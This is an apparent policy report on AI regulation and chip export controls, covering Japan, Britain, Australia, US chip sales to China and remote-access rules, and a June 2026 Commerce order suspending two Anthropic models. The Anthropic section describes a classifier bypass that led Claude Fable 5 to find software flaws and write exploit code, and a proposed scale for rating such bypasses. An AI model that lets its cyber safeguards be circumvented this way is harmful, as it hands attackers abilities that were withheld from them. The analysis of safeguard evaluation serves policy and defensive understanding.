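Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since 1 September 2025, sets up a government AI headquarters and a national plan. Companies are expected to cooperate with the government, which can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give advice or guidance. The Act does not require testing, and it has no compute threshold or fines.

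Japan's government wanted to encourage the use of AI, which had spread more slowly there than in other rich countries, and to rely on existing laws against particular harms. Japan has an AI safety institute that publishes voluntary guides to testing. Japanese users still benefit from tests that California or the EU requires, because developers usually sell the same models everywhere. This makes Japan's reliance on existing laws less risky, but leaves the country dependent on other governments' rules.

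### Britain's missing bill

Before winning the July 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In that month's King's Speech, which set out its plans for new laws, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Ministers then repeatedly postponed a bill. In February 2025 they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute but didn't give it a legal right to test models.

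The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. The proposed law would be broader than the one Labour promised because it would cover how organisations use AI as well as the development of frontier models. The committee can only put pressure on ministers to introduce a bill.

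The case for waiting is that developers already give the institute access, and a badly drafted law could make them less open or drive them away. But the institute had trouble at first getting models before release, which showed how much a voluntary system depends on the companies' goodwill. A short law guaranteeing access would address this without the delay of designing rules for every use of AI.

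### Australia's proposal for independent evaluation

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI and suggested applying them to general-purpose models. Developers would have had to test a model before release and show that they complied with the rules. The developer, an outside body or a regulator could have carried out the compliance assessment. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the proposal for separate mandatory guardrails, relied on existing laws instead, and funded an AI safety institute.

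Mandatory independent evaluation has since been proposed again in Australia but is not law. It would go further than the 2024 plan because developers could no longer choose to assess themselves, and further than Illinois's law if the evaluators tested the model as well as the company's compliance. Because the leading developers are based elsewhere, the government would have to enforce the requirement by controlling access to a fairly small market, and a company could respond by releasing its model there late. Australia could reduce that risk by accepting evaluations that developers already carry out for the EU, as long as the evaluators were independent.

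## Chip sales to China reopened, then remote access restricted, April 2025 to November 2026

While American states were writing their safety laws, the Trump administration stopped sales of one Nvidia chip to China, allowed them again, and then approved a much more powerful chip. In November 2026 it restricted the rental of American chips to Chinese companies by data centres in other countries, a practice that many companies had treated as legal.

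### The H20 stopped and released

Of the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could buy without a licence in early 2025, the H20 was the best for training or running large models. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to send China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or transfer rate. The 2023 thresholds were not based on either measure. Officials cited the risk that Chinese buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer. Nvidia took a loss of $4.5 billion that quarter on H20 stock and orders it could no longer use.

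The government had imposed the requirement by notifying Nvidia rather than publishing a rule, and it relaxed the requirement just as informally. In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a trade deal under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. He also argued that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. The link to the trade deal made the original control look less like a security measure, since the government had relaxed it in exchange for magnets within three months.

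In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the sales. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for processing licence applications. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect. The arrangement had little effect anyway, because Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter to April.

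### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25% of the proceeds. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, and the Rubin generation due to follow them.

The H200 has the H100's processor with more and faster memory. Its TPP is more than three times the level at which BIS had presumed denial of export licenses since 2023, and nearly seven times that of the H20. It is also better than the H20 and H100 at running trained models. Its memory is fast enough to generate about 69 tokens a second for a single user of a 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, compared with 57 for the H20 and 48 for the H100.

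David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had argued that sales of older American chips would take business from Huawei and keep Chinese developers using Nvidia's software. Critics answered that Chinese developers lacked computing power more than anything else. A developer can train a frontier model on the previous generation of chips if it can buy enough of them. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), about 2.3 H200s match one B200, although they use more electricity and need more connections between them.

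### Conditions in the January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a licence for every sale to China, but BIS now reviews applications for some chips case by case instead of presuming denial. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The table uses TPP figures from National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) and the manufacturers' published bandwidths.

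| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (limit 6,500) | Review for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The MI325X is 81 points, or 0.4%, below the TPP limit. The B200 exceeds that limit by 71% and the bandwidth limit by 23%. BIS evidently chose the limits to fit particular products, and it names the H200 and the MI325X as chips that meet them.

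The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia had designed the A800, the H800 and the H20 for China to fit within earlier export limits, but it could not use this policy to sell a new chip designed that way. For example, a new chip with half the B200's performance and bandwidth would not qualify, even though its TPP of about 18,000 and bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s would be within both limits.

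BIS also capped the total TPP of a product that a company may export to China and Macau at 50% of the total it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, for example, it could apply to export up to 500,000, with a combined TPP of about 7.9 billion. That is ten times the quota that the Diffusion Rule would have given India for three years. The cap is based on all American shipments since the product's launch, so it doesn't shrink when American buyers move on to newer chips.

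The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any American order for advanced chips or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. The second condition is hard for Nvidia to certify because TSMC makes H200 and Blackwell chips on closely related production lines.

Before export, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test each shipment in that country. It may test a sample, and it checks the chips' processing performance, memory and transfer rate against the application. The laboratory must have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. Testing should prevent an exporter from passing off a better chip as an H200, but it cannot show how the buyer will use the chip.

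BIS relies on what exporters and their customers report, although in 2022 it doubted that exporters could tell what a Chinese customer would do with a product. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and must describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer will screen its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also list intended remote users from China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran. The buyer may not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees.

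The new policy covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial for chips sent from a third country and for chips going to Chinese companies' sites abroad. A Chinese company might therefore get H200s for a data centre in Shanghai but probably not for one in Malaysia.

### The 25% tariff

President Trump dealt with the government's 25% share, which the January rule does not cover, in a separate proclamation on 14 January. He put a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, using a trade law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. The tariff applies within narrow technical limits that fit the H200 and the MI325X. Chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses are exempt.

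The tariff depends on the testing requirement. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so without that requirement Nvidia could have shipped them straight to China. Now they have to enter the United States for testing, and the importer pays 25% of their value at the border, or $7,500 on a $30,000 chip. The government collects its share as an import duty, which avoids the most obvious constitutional objection to the 15% arrangement. A challenger could still argue that a tariff on goods bound for China is in effect an export tax.

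### Beijing's discouragement of American chips

The Chinese government did more than the American conditions to keep sales low. On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia announced the H20's return, the CAC summoned the company to explain supposed security risks in the chip. Officials feared "backdoors" that might let someone track or disable it remotely, and American proposals for location tracking had made that idea more plausible. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. In August, officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, and in September the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told the largest ones to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November, Reuters reported that state-funded data centres had to use Chinese AI chips.

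Beijing treated the H200 much the same way. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers had been told to block the chip, and later that month that the government had approved a first batch for a few large technology companies. In February Nvidia told investors that Washington had licensed small quantities, but that the company had earned nothing from them and didn't know whether China would let them in. Few had shipped by July 2026.

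This evidence weakens Sacks's argument, because the Chinese government can refuse to let its companies become dependent on American chips. But it also supports those who warned that the controls would push China towards its own chips, since Chinese buyers had an obvious reason to plan around a supplier that stopped sales in April and resumed them in July. By mid-2026, the policy had affected China's computing power much less than either supporters or critics had expected, because so few of the chips had arrived.

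### Chinese buyers abroad and the May 2026 guidance

Chinese companies can also install computing power in other countries. Since October 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were delivered. The Diffusion Rule replaced the older country-based requirements with a worldwide one, which BIS then announced it would not enforce. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it was then unclear which parts of the earlier system still applied. An exporter could argue that the old requirement was no longer in the regulations and the new one was not being enforced, so it needed no licence to supply, for example, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary.

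BIS rejected that reading in guidance on 31 May 2026. It said the earlier controls had stayed in force, including the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers abroad.

BIS had the better argument on purchases. There was real confusion, but a careful exporter had plenty of warning. Section 744.23 of the EAR contained a licence requirement for these companies that was separate from the country-based rules. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, which summarised the May 2025 announcement, already listed companies with a Chinese parent among those still subject to controls. The January 2026 rule also kept the presumption of denial for them.

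But the older text did not clearly cover rentals, such as when a Singaporean company bought chips for its own data centre and rented them to a Chinese developer. In May 2025 BIS had called such rentals a "red flag" if the customer was training AI models, because the models might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. According to Mondaq, BIS also warned that a foreign company that trained models for Chinese customers could end up on the Entity List if those models could support such uses. Many companies concluded that ordinary commercial rental was still allowed. National Law Review notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, partly to serve Chinese customers remotely.

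### The limit of 12 million TPP

BIS restricted this business with an interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50), which took effect before the agency had considered public comments. The rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes it effective on publication in the Federal Register, which Morrison Foerster confirms happened on 19 November. Some accounts date the new controls from 15 November, the date on the agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), or from 16 November, when the text went on public display.

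The new section 744.24 of the EAR restricts sending advanced chips, or computers that contain them, to data centres outside the United States. The sender needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will be used to give companies from China, Macau or another Country Group D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. BIS reviews applications case by case.

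According to National Law Review, it takes 758 H100s or H200s, or 334 B200s, to exceed the threshold. Nvidia also sells B200s in racks of 72, and it takes five racks to exceed the threshold. The Diffusion Rule would have let each customer in a middle-group country buy more than twice the threshold amount every year without a licence.

A cluster of that size is small by frontier standards. At half their peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than eight years to perform 10^26 operations. But DeepSeek reported training V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same processing performance as H100s. A cluster of 758 chips could provide that many chip-hours in about five months. The BIS limit is therefore low enough to restrict smaller, efficient training runs as well as the largest ones, along with large-scale use of trained models.

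The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of "linked" data centres that share work as one system, even if they are far apart. So an operator can't avoid it by splitting a Chinese customer's chips between two linked data centres. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected companies. Those chips would be hard to combine for one training run, but the developer could use them to serve customers or run separate experiments.

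### Indirect access and the exemption

The rule also covers computing power supplied "for" a Chinese company through an intermediary. For example, if a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H100s in Japan to train a model for a Chinese bank, the requirement applies when the chip exporter has reason to know of the arrangement, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS also mentions customers who provide models to Chinese companies, so the rule could cover a developer that sells access to its own chatbot in China.

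BIS exempts computing power for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to rank or suggest products and content, which it considers less of a security threat. The data centre may use the exempted computing power only for this purpose, and WilmerHale points out that systems that generate new content don't qualify. The exporter must also report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption will be difficult to police, because a data centre can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model.

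A larger gap is that the controls cover only exports and changes of use in foreign countries. As National Law Review points out, a Chinese company can apparently still rent thousands of chips in Virginia without a licence under this rule. American authorities can monitor and search a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Malaysia, which makes the gap less serious, but the Chinese customer gets the same computing power in either place.

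### Duties for chip sellers

A seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking who will use the chips. BIS expects the seller to find out how the data centre screens customers, including whether people or companies in China own or control them directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller has knowledge of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

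The ownership check is meant to catch Chinese companies that move their headquarters or split off a foreign business. It is the most demanding part of the rule, since a chip seller may have to learn about the shareholders of companies it has no contract with. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The new threshold equals about 95 servers with eight H100s each, which together use roughly one megawatt.

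The duty continues after delivery. A data centre may serve only Japanese customers when its chips are bought and later rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. BIS treats that change of use as a new transfer, so the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in the original purchase. American cloud companies have no general exemption for their data centres abroad.

### Five more countries and foreign chip designers

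The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers these countries more likely than most to be used for diverting chips to China. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the chips and their users. An American cloud company could therefore import 5,000 H200s into Malaysia without a licence under this part of the rule, but would need one under section 744.24 if it planned to rent 1,000 of them to Chinese companies.

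National Law Review reports that BIS will decide applications for the five countries case by case, considering how well each country's export controls work and how closely it cooperates on enforcement. The Commerce Department can add more countries, and it threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia had already begun to respond in the week before BIS released the rule, when its trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

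Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates among the countries subject to new licence requirements, with an exception for preapproved companies, but BIS names only the five countries in its own summary. The Emirates came under a licence requirement in October 2023, so any provision on them would change the terms of that requirement rather than extend the controls to a new country.

BIS also tightened the rules for factories that make or package chips for foreign designers. It already presumed that certain advanced processors were restricted AI chips unless the factory could show otherwise. The new rule removes some of the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer comes from China, one of the five countries or certain others. It also requires a licence to ship restricted AI chips anywhere unless BIS has approved or authorised their designer. This is aimed at Chinese companies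 that design their own chips and have them made abroad. But Holland & Knight warn that it will also disrupt Israeli designers, who can't qualify as "authorised" and must get individual approval.

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, removing its country groups and control number 4E091, the entry for model weights. BIS kept the provision that extended the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips worldwide.

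### The 90-day period and the older rule

Data centres that provided significant computing power to Chinese companies before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift. But the practical threat is clear enough, because a data centre that can't buy new American chips will soon lose customers.

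Since 2023, section 744.23 had required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" from China. BIS also states in the new rule that this requirement always covered more than direct sales. In its view, a shipment to a foreign data centre was "for" a Chinese company if that company had bought the chips through someone else, or if it was the main remote user, with more than half of the data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

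The two controls can apply to different data centres. In each of these hypothetical cases, one Chinese company rents H100s in a third country:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented | TPP rented | Share of the data centre | Licence requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 7.9 million | 5% | None under either test |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | 10% | New section 744.24 |
| 600 | 400 | 6.3 million | 67% | Older section 744.23, as BIS reads it |

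The claim about the older rule is doubtful. It contradicts BIS's earlier advice on renting out computing power, and in October 2023 BIS asked cloud providers about possible controls on their services, which it would have had little reason to do if it had just imposed one. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions contestable. The word "for" does cover more than "to", and BIS has a good case when a Chinese company secretly paid for the hardware, but a much weaker one against a data centre that bought its own chips and openly rented most of them to a Chinese customer. Operators now have to choose between reporting something they believed was legal and risking a penalty.

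### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, shows why officials wanted to know more about chip buyers' customers and owners. It split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and became a large buyer of Nvidia's chips in South-East Asia. In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products, and that the Commerce Department was investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Singapore's police were also investigating. Nvidia said it had found no sign that Megaspeed had diverted chips.

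In November 2026, days before BIS released its rule, Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang resigned amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites TechCrunch. The Vanguard USA also reports that the US government had wanted to put Megaspeed on a restricted list. These are allegations, and a link to an alleged spy would not by itself show that Megaspeed sent chips to China or that Huang knew of any wrongdoing.

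Megaspeed would have broken the 2023 rules if it sent the chips to China without a licence, but public evidence has not established that it did. Renting them to Chinese companies from Malaysia or Indonesia was legal until 19 November 2026, as most exporters understood the rules. The new rule would have restricted such rentals whatever the investigators find.

### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia argued throughout 2025 that the controls were hurting the United States. In May, Huang called them a failure. He said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that local companies had gained the talent and determination to replace Nvidia. Nvidia also argued that China's military would not depend on American chips, because the US government could cut off supplies or support at any time.

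The loss of market share is plausible and costly for Nvidia. But it doesn't show that China has more computing power than it would have had with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, which is the comparison that matters for security. The argument about the military is even weaker, given BIS's evidence that a Chinese military university had built supercomputers with American processors.

Remote access makes the commercial argument harder to assess. A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia still uses Nvidia's software and pays a foreign operator that buys American hardware. The US government can also cut off that operator's future supplies, which gives it more influence than it has over chips in Shanghai. These are good reasons to prefer rental to direct sales, but the administration's H200 policy does nearly the opposite. An approved buyer in China can own the chips, while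 a foreign data centre needs a licence to rent that buyer more than about 750. BIS reviews both kinds of application case by case, so it could correct this through its decisions, but the rules don't require it to.

The Bureau of Industry and Security made the unusual announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release. WilmerHale read the announcement as a sign that agencies had disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

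### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle the doubts about BIS's authority. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 Act to let BIS control remote use of a restricted item in the same way as its export. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law by 18 November, the day before the new rule took effect.

Without the bill, BIS has to base its control on the movement or use of hardware. That works well for new sales, because BIS can clearly attach conditions to a chip's export. The legal basis is weaker for chips already in a foreign data centre when a Chinese customer begins to rent them. For those, BIS relies on the EAR's definition of a transfer within a country, which includes a change in an item's end use. A challenger could argue that the operator still owns the chips and still uses them to sell computing power, and that BIS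 would not have asked Congress for a new power if it already had one.

If the Senate does not pass the bill before 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse that day and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Comments on the rule close 16 days after that date, and existing data centres need their licences about six weeks after it.

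## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 applied to two Anthropic models and lasted 18 days. It treated remote use of an AI model as an export while the Remote Access Security Act was still pending in Congress. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

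### From release to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) to block dangerous cyber tasks. Anyone who bypassed the classifiers could therefore use abilities that Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

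On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found such a bypass. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

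The two sides disagree about what happened on the calls. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, wrote that officials told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the bypass and that he refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A source close to the company denies that it ever refused to fix a problem (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic may have been willing to fix the model but refused to withdraw it on the evidence it had heard. A source also told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release several times and that officials had not objected.

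### The authority behind the letter

Lutnick issued the order as an "is informed" letter rather than a public rule, and Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence to send or release either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, set no end date and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

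Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds cited for the order. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

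Neither ground fits the order well. Section 744.22 is about particular countries, but the order also covered a hospital in Britain and a law office in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had completed the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. In the same letter, they asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

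Lutnick did not rely on 4E091, the unenforced 2025 control on model weights. It would not have helped him, because it did not cover use through an app.

### Deemed exports and a hosted model

When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, they send a prompt to a data centre and get back an answer, while the weights stay on the servers. The order treated giving that person access as an export of the model. It also applied the deemed-export rule, so giving access to a Canadian in Seattle counted as an export too.

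Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is lawful. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and a Fable user sees neither the model's weights nor its code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. Mayer Brown adds that BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over a network, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, is not an export. Those opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

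Commerce could answer that access resembles a transfer, because a rival can use it to copy part of a model's ability through distillation. But the deemed-export rule leaves out compiled software, which poses a similar risk because engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

The government had a better case for narrower controls. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal framework was at least plausible. Of the three possible targets he considered, weights are the clearest fit, but controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the bypass. Certain answers might also count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary to develop or use controlled tools for cyberattacks. But to justify cutting off all foreign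 access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block those answers.

No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled (The Next Web, 2026), but dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls.

### Why a nationality test shut out Americans too

The order still allowed US citizens and permanent residents to use both models, but Anthropic cut off their access too because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. A billing address or internet connection can suggest a customer's location, but not their nationality.

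Many people also used Fable through other companies' products. If a Chicago firm had built Fable into its programming tool, for example, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of everyone using that tool. Greenberg Traurig warned that the controls could also apply to automated agents and internal systems that sent foreign employees' requests to the model.

This explanation is more convincing for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5, which had only a few known customers. But those customers could also have had foreign staff, and sorting them all in one evening would have been hard.

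The nationality test also fit the danger poorly. An American criminal could use a bypass as easily as a foreign one, and the licence requirement did not stop Anthropic from serving Americans. Everyone lost access to Fable 5, as officials had wanted that afternoon, only because the company could not cut off foreign nationals alone.

### The dispute over the bypass

The bypass was a way of wording requests that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. Sacks described the result as a working cyber weapon. Administration officials told Fox Business that the technique gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos. One official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed Mythos's level.

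Anthropic disputed almost all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the finding as narrow and said it had produced only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. By the end of June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) had given a slightly more serious account, saying that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws.

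The company then tested other models itself and reported that its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the order restricted foreigners' access to an ability they could already get from a Chinese developer.

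But the tests compared the models only on the flaws in Amazon's report, so they don't show how much more a skilled attacker could have got from Fable 5 with the same technique and several weeks of work. Anthropic said the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

Some outsiders supported the company. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with what the report contained, and that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The signatories argued that the order took the best models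 away from defenders.

The government has apparently not published its own technical case for the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he said that work belonged elsewhere in the Commerce Department and named CAISI. Yet Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic described CAISI's view accurately, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency order, although safeguards that are strong overall can still have a serious gap.

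Officials may have had other reasons for the order. Albergotti, citing one anonymous source, reported that they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House did not raise this in talks about the bypass. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether security was the real motive, according to CyberScoop, while Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. But Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, publicly agreed with the administration's concern about the models, according to Steptoe.

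### The terms of the return

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's from the controls. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it returned first because the government could approve its users by name. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

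Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, and repeated attempts could still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic said that the few answers that did get through might not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. However, the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

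In return for the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. In its own, more specific announcement, the company promised government testers early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security and to those models' safeguards, along with help from its technical staff and computing power for tests and research. It also promised to tell officials about significant bypasses and let them test the fixes.

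The company did not say how many days the testers would have, or what would happen if they objected to a release. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the specific terms of the agreement with Commerce remain undisclosed. The firm, which represented Legion LegalTech, adds that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. That right gives the commitments more force than CAISI's earlier testing agreements, which were not legally binding.

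### A scale for the severity of bypasses

The dispute was harder to resolve because developers and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

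An assessor scores a bypass on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many different kinds of attack does it work for?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

The sum of the scores determines the level. Assessors may raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but may not lower it. If the answer to the first question is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is rated CJS-0.

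Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but today it would be rated CJS-0 because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

Based on Anthropic's own test results, the bypass Amazon found would probably also score zero on the first question. If officials were right that it gave access to Mythos's full abilities, it would score much higher. With the scale, the two sides would have seen exactly where they disagreed, but someone would still have had to run comparison tests that both trusted. The draft also doesn't set a level at which a government should restrict a model.

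### Speed without a procedure

The government got Fable 5 offline about a day after Amazon's call. That speed would have been valuable if the bypass had let thousands of people attack banks or hospitals. The European Commission, by contrast, must evaluate a model and find a serious concern before it can ask a developer to restrict it. An American agency that had to propose a rule and wait for comments would take months. But a letter like Lutnick's could not have recalled an open-weight model.

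The need for speed explains the first few days of the order but not the other two weeks. Commerce published no criteria for imposing or lifting the order, offered no hearing and set no deadline for its own decision. Kessler told the House committee that "is informed" letters, unlike licence decisions, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases but wants Congress to set a transparent and fair procedure. A law could allow an immediate order that expires within days unless officials show their evidence to the company and an independent reviewer. This would have let the government stop Fable 5 just as quickly but required it to justify keeping the model offline.

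Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order under which sharing models with the government before release was voluntary. Kessler said in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools" at its disposal if they did not share their models this way. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request. A person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was effectively a licensing regime. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that the government's unpredictability did not improve security and was bad for investors.

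### Allies and customers

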